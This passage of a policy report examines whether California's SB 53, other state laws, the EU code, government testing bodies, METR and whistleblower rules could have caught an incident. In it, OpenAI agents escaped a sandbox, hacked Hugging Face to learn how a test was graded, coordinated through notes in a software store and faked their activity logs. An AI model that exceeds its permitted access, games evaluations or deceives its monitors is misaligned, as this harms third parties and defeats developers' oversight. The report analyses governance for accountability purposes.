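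Large developers must also send the office a summary of "any assessment" they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could provide a warning before anyone is hurt, but the law sets no minimum content. At the time of the break-in, a single science adviser at the office was responsible for reviewing them, and Transformer points out that even the governor could not force a company to act on what the adviser found.

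The public sees almost none of this information. The reporting section, available from the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts both incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law. The office may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, it must also give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report, anonymized and aggregated, on the incidents it has reviewed, omitting anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

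Apart from deception, every event on SB 53's reporting list involves harm that has already happened, although lawmakers wrote in the preamble that timely reports would keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". A volcano observatory under a similar rule would have to report an eruption that killed people, but usually not the earthquakes that came before it.

### Applying the definition to OpenAI

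The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control both require a death or injury, and no account of the break-in mentions one. The agents plainly escaped the limits OpenAI had set, but that alone does not make the incident reportable under either clause.

The agents' conduct fits the catastrophic harm clause well, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the damage was far too small to qualify. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, which could not plausibly have cost close to $1 billion.

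The answer is less obvious for deception. METR's investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. A model that does this seems to be deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring.

SB 53 excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report from the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, states more broadly that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed its test to measure how well models could exploit software flaws. Some of the agents' earlier misconduct, in May, took place during training, so the exception for evaluations would not obviously apply to it either.

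Whether the deception showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk is harder to settle, and the law does not define the phrase. Agents that can break into one company unsupervised might do enormous damage at another, such as a bank or an electricity supplier. OpenAI could reply that these agents were only trying to find out how a test would be graded and did limited damage. Competent lawyers could defend either position, and OpenAI is the first to decide which is right.

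Most commentators concluded that OpenAI did not have to report. Mackenzie Arnold, an AI policy lawyer, wrote soon after the announcement, when OpenAI had published only a short account, that the break-in seemingly would not qualify under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, because lawmakers had set the threshold so high that "almost nothing qualifies" (quoted in Transformer). Snow gave the state's view, that OpenAI had no duty to report, more than two weeks before OpenAI's full technical report appeared. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law, but it does not explain why faked logs would fall outside the deception clause. The law's text is more open to the opposite reading than the press coverage suggested.

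### Whether a report would have helped

Suppose California had required OpenAI to report the agents' behaviour within 15 days of staff recognizing it. A report on what on-call staff learned on June 27 would have been due on July 12, the day after agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. A report on the takeover that responders found on July 5 would have been due on July 20, by which time Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion on its own.

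With a 72-hour deadline, the two reports would have been due on June 30 and July 8, both before the break-in. The shorter deadline could therefore have made a difference if OpenAI's staff had understood what they were seeing.

The reports would then have reached an office with no duty to warn anyone. SB 53 names the government bodies that may receive a copy, but it does not mention companies in danger. An official could perhaps have called Hugging Face with a general warning, though the law sets out no procedure for doing so.

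The 15-day limit would have put little pressure on OpenAI to report the break-in itself. The company voluntarily announced its involvement two weeks before a report would have been due, and the announcement was more public than the report the law would have required. According to KQED, a spokesperson also told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

### What lawmakers took out

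Lawmakers weakened SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis from September 11, 2025, lists the changes. An earlier draft would have made companies publish their risk assessments for internally used models, but the final version replaced this with confidential summaries. Lawmakers also narrowed the definitions of some critical safety incidents to require actual harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

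Companies had fiercely opposed publishing the internal-use reports, according to Transformer. If the requirement to publish them had survived, outsiders might have learned in the spring or early summer of 2026 whether OpenAI had assessed the persistent research model that later caused most of the trouble. The published reports might also have been just a few cautious paragraphs. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told Transformer that there is "no way to know from the outside" what companies now file.

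State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, at first defended it, telling KQED shortly after OpenAI's announcement that he still thought it was strong but that the work was not finished. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that in February he thought SB 53 would make a good national standard, but that it was too early to judge its effectiveness.

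By September Wiener was emphasizing what California had lost when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. Wiener told Mission Local he believed it would have covered the OpenAI incident because the state would have had several ways to trigger it. The two statements are compatible, since SB 53 was the version the governor would sign. But Wiener was running for Congress and had a motive to criticize the veto, and nobody can now test how a regulator would have applied SB 1047. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, claimed more cautiously that California could at least have started setting up mandatory audits sooner.

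### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of RAISE on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert. She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it with California's text, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the compromise that followed. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, and the state's governor signed it in July 2026.

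The European Union's AI Act already covers general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how signatories can meet their obligations, including the duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI has signed the code.

| | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | The same four events as in California | Events similar to California's | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure |
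| Deadline | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Who receives it | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Internal use | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Regular risk summaries to the emergency management agency | Incident reporting throughout a model's life, but detailed model reports only once it is on the market |
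| What the public sees | An anonymized yearly report from 2028 | An anonymized yearly report from 2028, and redacted audit reports | No duty to publish incident reports |
| Who verifies | No independent auditor | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | The AI Office, which can request more documents |

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of RAISE, starts the 72-hour clock when a company learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot put off its report until it has finished investigating. Illinois uses the same standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But New York copied California's four kinds of incident word for word, so a faster deadline would not have produced a report on the OpenAI break-in if the break-in was not one of those four kinds.

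The Illinois law may be slightly broader. *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, a summary by the small law firm MS Law Group, lists as reportable any incident that signals a materially increased catastrophic risk. This could be a loose paraphrase of California's deception clause. Arnold did not think the Illinois law would have covered the break-in.

The EU's rule looks the most likely to apply, because a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is injured. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. It is less clear whether the rule covers the unreleased research model. Kwon and Casper argue that the Act would cover most models that companies use internally, because companies usually build them into larger systems for their "own use". That argument is weaker if nobody uses the system in Europe. The reporting deadline also runs only from when a company knows that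 its model was involved in a serious incident. OpenAI knew that on July 20, so the EU might have received a prompt report of the break-in but no warning beforehand.

### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper examined these rules as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps in how the rules treat internal models. New York has since finished its law, and Illinois has passed one that they did not consider.

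They thought it unclear when internal use triggers a review. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word, even in New York's final text. Both laws also require public transparency reports only when a company makes a model available to others. OpenAI never meant to release its research model, so it might never have had to publish such a report. Incident reporting avoids this gap because it applies to any frontier model, released or not.

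Another problem is that companies assess models at fixed times while internal models keep changing. In the OpenAI case, only 60 days passed between the first note in the software store and the break-in, so the whole episode could fall between two quarterly summaries. The EU's Code is more sensible in principle because it requires a new assessment when a model's abilities or tools change materially, but the company decides which changes are material.

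The newer laws have made the most progress on the third gap, which was that regulators know only what companies tell them. Unlike California, New York and Illinois require large developers to register, although a register doesn't show which models the companies have internally. Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

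The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain each departure from it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Transformer objects that auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good. That is a serious limit, and a yearly audit would probably have come too late to stop the break-in. Still, an auditor could ask whether OpenAI followed its plan when staff let the test continue on June 27.

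According to the state, California received no mandatory report because the incidents did not cause enough harm to require one. The gaps described above were not the reason, since the state had authority over OpenAI and its unreleased models, and the law set a reporting deadline. A future law could define internal use precisely and require audits and monthly assessments, but if it kept the same harm threshold, companies still would not have to report incidents like those of May and June.

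### What followed

On August 3 Hugging Face's chief executive called for laws that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI made its own proposal on August 21, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to keep models from getting around a company's internal controls. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal's key sentences.

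The word "could" is an improvement, because it would let a company act on an attempted attack before it succeeds. But the proposal as worded requires monitoring and does not clearly require the company to report what it finds. It is also limited to attacks on third parties. If agents took over only OpenAI's own servers, that would not count as a "serious incident", even though the takeover at the start of July was one of the best warnings of what came next.

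Some coverage treated OpenAI's request for rules on unreleased models as a reversal. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) describes the shift on SB 53 as a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about the cost of conflicting state rules but did not mention the bill by name. Calvin welcomed the specific request but found OpenAI's professed support for the law "a little funny". A more cynical explanation, which The Next Web attributes to a Business Insider journalist, is that OpenAI could use the request to advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and take credit for restraining them.

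OpenAI published the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and no amendment seems to have closed the gap. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53 published on November 10, says California will still need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The report defends the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the state checks their claims, and describes SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later laws. That is reasonable, but the law will produce little evidence about incidents if companies rarely have to report them.

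Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law does require a yearly review, with the first due by January 1, 2027. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend whether to update certain definitions. The Assembly committee's analysis lists these as "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine the companies the law covers. But the review does not have to consider what counts as a critical safety incident. New York's office has more ways to respond, because it can write regulations and must include any recommended changes to the law in its yearly report.

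Newsom signed two bills on auditing in 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors with standards for their independence. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes audits that "can assess" whether a system complies with state law. Despite the headline, that falls short of requiring every frontier developer to hire an auditor. California may eventually have qualified people to check the companies' reports, but it would still need to make the companies give them access.

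California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also announced an investigation into the break-in, and members of Congress have demanded records from OpenAI with little success. Bonta may have grounds to act under SB 53 even if OpenAI had no duty to report the incident. The law requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, which must cover the risk that an internal model evades oversight. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An investigation could establish who at OpenAI knew what in May and June, but only months after Hugging Face could have used the information.

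### Should the reports be confidential?

There are sensible reasons to keep incident reports confidential. A company that expects its report to become public will ask its lawyers to remove anything that could embarrass it or help someone sue. It may also interpret "critical safety incident" as narrowly as it can. If the report is confidential, its engineers might admit that they misread an alert, which is the kind of detail a regulator most needs.

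Security is a stronger reason to keep reports confidential. In early July 2026, a full report from OpenAI would have described a newly discovered flaw in software that other companies also used. Publishing it before the supplier had fixed the flaw would have helped attackers. Reports on internal use can also reveal research strategy to competitors. Because of these risks, California's law restricts the internal-use reports to state staff with a specific need to see them.

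These are good arguments for withholding details, but much weaker ones for hiding that an incident happened. OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, which a sealed report in Sacramento would not have done.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether companies obey the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that studied the bill, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the public hears of no incidents, there may have been none, companies may have failed to report them, or the reports may be confidential. Shortly before the law took effect, a Stanford University group found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters.

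The yearly report will help only a little. According to CalMatters, it will not identify the models involved, and even lawmakers' copies may be redacted to protect trade secrets. An anonymized total can show that incidents are becoming more common, but a company cannot use it to check whether its own systems have the same weakness.

A short public notice with a confidential annex would address most concerns on both sides. HS Orka's alarms work on much the same principle. California's form already includes a short, plain statement of what happened. If lawmakers lifted the records exemption for that statement, the office could remove anything dangerous and publish the rest within days. Companies would still dislike the publicity, and some would probably report less willingly, so the state would also need a clearer definition and a way to check that companies were reporting.

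Under current law, the first yearly report is due from January 2027 and will cover the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed. The office has decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, so the report may well leave it out.

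## Government institutes and outside evaluators

California has to wait for a company to report an incident. A government can also send its own experts to test a company's models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, does this testing. CAISI has no legal right to see a model, so it works under voluntary agreements with companies.

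By May 2026 five developers had signed testing agreements with CAISI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in 2024, and a spokesperson described these as "ongoing" on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supplied models with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see what a model could do when it did not refuse. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

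*US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the tests concentrate on hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI's testers could therefore have learned that OpenAI's persistent research model was good at breaking into computers. They would have been much less likely to learn that agents were leaving one another notes in a software store, because that happened on OpenAI's own network during the company's training and testing.

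According to NIST, the government's 40 evaluations included "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased", though some of these may have been awaiting launch. NIST describes the agreements mainly as a way to evaluate models before public release, but a model that a company keeps for its own staff is never released. The administration has not disclosed the agreements' details, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies that sign them must submit such models for testing.

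Later in May the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The text survives in a NIST email bulletin.

### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2 President Trump signed an order on early government access to AI models, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It tells federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme with developers, which has four parts:

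1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If the model does qualify, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners".
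4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

A draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order explicitly does not authorize a compulsory licence or permit for new models. Developers also still decide when to release a model, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*.

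If the scheme works, a bank or an electricity supplier could prepare for a new model's hacking abilities before criminals can use them. In this respect, it resembles a volcano warning more than California's reporting rule does. But the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, and OpenAI's persistent research model had no planned release date. The company could have asked the government to assess the model during development, but it was not required to.

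The White House finalized the scheme on August 3, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It tests models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the government had not released the document, the measures it would use or companies' start date. More than a month later the document was still secret, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

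AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* quotes Aya Ibrahim of the institute, a research group critical of the industry, objecting that the public cannot judge whether the tests are any good or see who is helping to shape the scheme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related problem that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside has the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake.

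The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because models can learn the answers to widely distributed tests and their scores then become meaningless. That reason does not apply to the scheme's rules, since publishing a deadline or a list of participants would not help a model pass.

### Voluntary tests beside compulsory bans

The US government can also force a company to withdraw a model. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic pull its Mythos model and the public version, Fable, over concerns that users could bypass the models' safeguards, according to the broadcaster KEYT. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its most advanced model. A developer therefore has reason to wonder how the government might respond if it refuses a "voluntary" test. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin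 and Ford, 2026) described a Senate bill requiring approval before each release as in effect formalizing what the administration was already doing.

CAISI had little part in those decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company had to take it offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer reports that the outcome depended on a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. USGS scientists do not decide on evacuations either, but they publish their assessment, so residents can compare it with the governor's decision. Nobody outside the government could compare the decisions about Mythos with CAISI's assessment.

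### The centre stops publishing its assessments

In June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this from The Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed sources. The pause seems to have lasted into November 2026, when AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress began asking why in August.

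The same article reports that the administration dismissed one director of the centre within days of hiring him in April, and that his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now filling in. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead officials to soften findings that the industry dislikes, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan, which is less than half of what the Interior Department requested for the volcano programme in fiscal year 2025.

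In the autumn the centre was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the president's preferred term for AI. It still publishes some work. In October its partner Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI, released 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. Scale tried about 30 models on them and found that the models usually answered even when they recognized that the information could be used for harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

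The centre also worked with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency on ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. They cover agents that act without instruction to get round their operators' controls, as happened at OpenAI, and they recommend notifying the government. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as voluntary. The same month, however, a White House task force said that disclosing security incidents was an obligation, though it named no penalty (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The guidance is useful to companies, but the public cannot learn from it what the centre has found in any particular company's models.

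The administration has also asked the companies to arrange more of the checking themselves. In late September, AI leaders signed an agreement with Trump, who called it morally binding. They promised to set up internal safety teams, work with independent auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. The companies are supposed to hire the auditors by December 31, and the committee is to meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). An auditor who spends months inside a company could learn more than a government tester who sees one model. But the company hires the auditor, and the administration has not said how it will check that companies keep their promises.

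### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, also depends on companies' consent. The government set it up in 2023, and it has no direct regulatory powers. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. AP's estimate of eight times the funding apparently leaves out CAISI's loan.

The two institutes have an agreement to share research and testing. In November 2024 they published joint results from pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards held up.

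Some of the British institute's findings now reach the public through system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and its risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British have been better at finding them. That may be right, but CAISI could also have found problems that it reported only in confidence. Companies decide what goes in their system cards, and readers cannot see what was left out.

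The institute's lack of regulatory powers matters most for models that a company uses only internally. A developer about to launch a product has reasons to let the institute look for flaws, since customers will find them anyway and outside testing looks good in a system card. It has less to gain from showing the institute an internal model, and the institute cannot require access.

When the institute finds a problem, it has good access to people who can act. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organizations defend their computers. But most of the companies it tests are American, so Britain has less power over them than the US government does. The US government, however, has made less use of its own experts.

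### METR's report on four companies

METR, the nonprofit whose researchers later studied the Hugging Face incident, has no government powers, but it obtained broader access than the agreements with CAISI are known to provide. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models at the time and see the raw text of the models' reasoning. The companies also answered questions about information they do not normally make public, such as how their staff used AI, how they monitored it and how fast it was improving.

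The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could use in a public report on all four, which came out in May. They saw a draft a week before publication and could comment, but they had no right to approve the report. Under some earlier arrangements, METR needed a company's approval to publish at all.

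METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made such a deployment very hard to find and shut down.

It also expected this resistance to increase substantially within months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about two months after the report appeared, so the warning was well timed. But it was also very general, like a statement that a region's volcanoes are becoming more active. No one at Hugging Face could have learned from it that agents were already looking for test materials on the company's site.

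The report also documents 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) gives the sources as public documents, METR's own tests and private disclosures from the companies. The private disclosures are the most valuable, because otherwise only the companies would have known about those incidents. The collection cannot show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many the companies did not mention.

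The companies had considerable control over the evidence. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could have withdrawn without the public hearing about it. Four companies finished, but readers can't tell whether any others started. Companies could also remove or anonymize details about themselves. METR promised to mention this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

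METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the report. It did not contest many of the redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says it stands by its conclusions, considers the exercise an excellent step forward and wants clearer disclosure standards next time.

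One reader was less generous, commenting under the online summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems broadly true, because a company that refuses METR loses some good publicity, while METR loses its evidence. But the companies gave up their veto over the final text, which suggests that METR had some bargaining power. METR also avoided comparisons, so it withheld which of the four companies was the most careful, which a regulator or customer would particularly want to know.

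### Six days at OpenAI

After the break-in, METR had a chance to investigate OpenAI in more detail. On July 28 it published a description of what an independent inquiry into such an incident should involve. It agreed on terms with OpenAI the next day, and METR's researchers arrived that evening.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and the agreement limited them to seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. They did not have to judge how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned remedies were adequate. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out.

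The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which record what individual agents did and how they reasoned. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, which METR believes cover the vast majority of the agents that used the main message board in the period.

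The investigators' access still fell short of what METR had asked for in July:

| What METR wants for a full investigation | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts, or working copies of the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, and more data on request, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
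| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

OpenAI had a reasonable explanation for the most serious gap. It said it had also withdrawn the research model from its own researchers, and few people would want a company to restart a model that had just broken into another company's servers. As a result, though, the investigators could read what the model had done but not test what it would do in a slightly different situation.

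METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate, because many of the transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident, to analyse the evidence. They warn that AI agents had much worse judgement than human researchers and that the agents' work was difficult to check. With only six days and no computing budget, METR had few alternatives, though a public body with its own computers could have used another company's model.

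OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report. The private version had more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They were allowed to describe the terms of their engagement and to disclose, in a note on the first page, whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the report did not otherwise mention. According to that note, OpenAI had removed nothing of that kind.

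The investigators also edited the report for tone, emphasis and structure after hearing from OpenAI. METR says they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern influenced how they drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions. They still stand by their findings and say the inquiry set an excellent precedent.

The report itself gives some support to their defence. They disagreed with OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face, and they published many details unflattering to the company. OpenAI also gave them more data after they had written about the limits of the first set, though it could have ended their work instead. The admission still makes the report harder to interpret. Where the investigators don't criticise something, a reader cannot tell whether they found nothing wrong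 or decided that it was not worth an argument.

### What an observatory has that these evaluators lack

Seismometers at a well-equipped volcano send data day and night, whereas AI evaluators mostly see a model at one moment. METR's assessment of the four companies ended on March 16, five weeks before the first stray file OpenAI lists from its software store. By the time METR published in May, agents were already using the store as a message board. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026 and thinks regular assessments of a whole company would work better than a review of each new model. Even two assessments a year would have been too few to catch the events of that summer. According to *AI #197*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI has since said it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. That would be closer to an observatory's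 continuous monitoring, depending on how long the evaluators stay and what they can see.

CAISI, the British institute and METR all have their own tests. These show what a model can do at the time of testing, much as a flight over Mount Spurr shows how much gas is coming out that morning. The instruments that run all the time, such as monitors and activity logs, belong to the developer. Iceland's Met Office also relies on a company's gauge, but it can recognize a false alarm by comparing the gauge with its own seismometers. The investigators at OpenAI had no comparable network, but they could check some of OpenAI's records against others and against what Hugging Face had published.

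Volcanologists often need a landowner's permission to install a station. If they cannot get it, or cannot afford the helicopter, they can still learn something from a distance, as they did at Mount Kupreanof, because earthquake waves and ash travel beyond the property. An AI model running on a company's own computers gives off no such signal unless it gets out, as the agents on the German wiki did. None of these evaluators can inspect a model without the company's permission, and AP points out that the large AI companies can limit evaluators' access or do without them. The export controls on Mythos show that the US government can stop a model's distribution, but that power does not give its testers a right to inspect a model that the company does not plan to distribute. Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028, the closest that any of the state laws comes to a right of entry.

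*Right to publish.* METR has no official standing, yet since June 2026 it has told the public more about the leading companies' internal models than CAISSI has. METR could publish its report on the four companies without their approval, although each company controlled its own confidential information. CAISSI needs White House consent to publish, at least in practice. If its testers found that an unreleased model was dangerous, they could tell other officials, and the government would then hold the signal as well as the company. That could be enough to prevent harm if the officials acted, but it would not help a company like Hugging Face unless somebody warned it.

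A president could put similar pressure on USGS, whose scientists are also federal employees, but they could point to a statute that gives their agency the job of warning people about volcanoes. Transformer reports that, as of July 2026, no law set out CAISI's responsibilities.

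## Employees who report or speak publicly

METR needed OpenAI's permission to read its agents' transcripts. OpenAI's staff see such records at work, and some of them knew about the agents' message board long before the public did. Apart from managers, employees are the only people who routinely see a developer's internal warning signals. They can also speak without the company's consent, though they may lose their jobs for it.

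An employee who is worried about a model can tell someone inside the company, report to an authority or go public. Telling someone inside is fastest, because a manager can stop a test the same afternoon. An authority such as an attorney general can demand documents, but it may take months and may not tell anyone else. Going public is the surest way to reach a company like Hugging Face, but it has the least legal protection.

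All three channels depend on someone recognizing the warning signal. The on-call staff who traced the network scan at OpenAI on June 27 thought the test could continue, so they had no reason to blow the whistle.

### The gap in ordinary whistleblower law

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that protections for private-sector workers generally cover specific kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws, except New York's, protect only reports that someone has broken the law. Training a dangerous model may be legal, so these laws may not protect an employee who reports it.

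The Whistleblower Protection Act lets federal employees report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law, and courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. A USGS seismologist therefore has stronger legal protection for reporting a danger than most engineers at AI companies have, although the seismologist needs it much less.

Contracts can also keep people quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That July, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements could penalize staff for going to federal authorities. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024)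 reports the company's response that in May it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, and that its policy protected reports to any government agency.

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53, the California law that also requires incident reports, has given some AI employees specific whistleblower protection since January 2026. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

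The employee may then tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague authorized to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the disclosure. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

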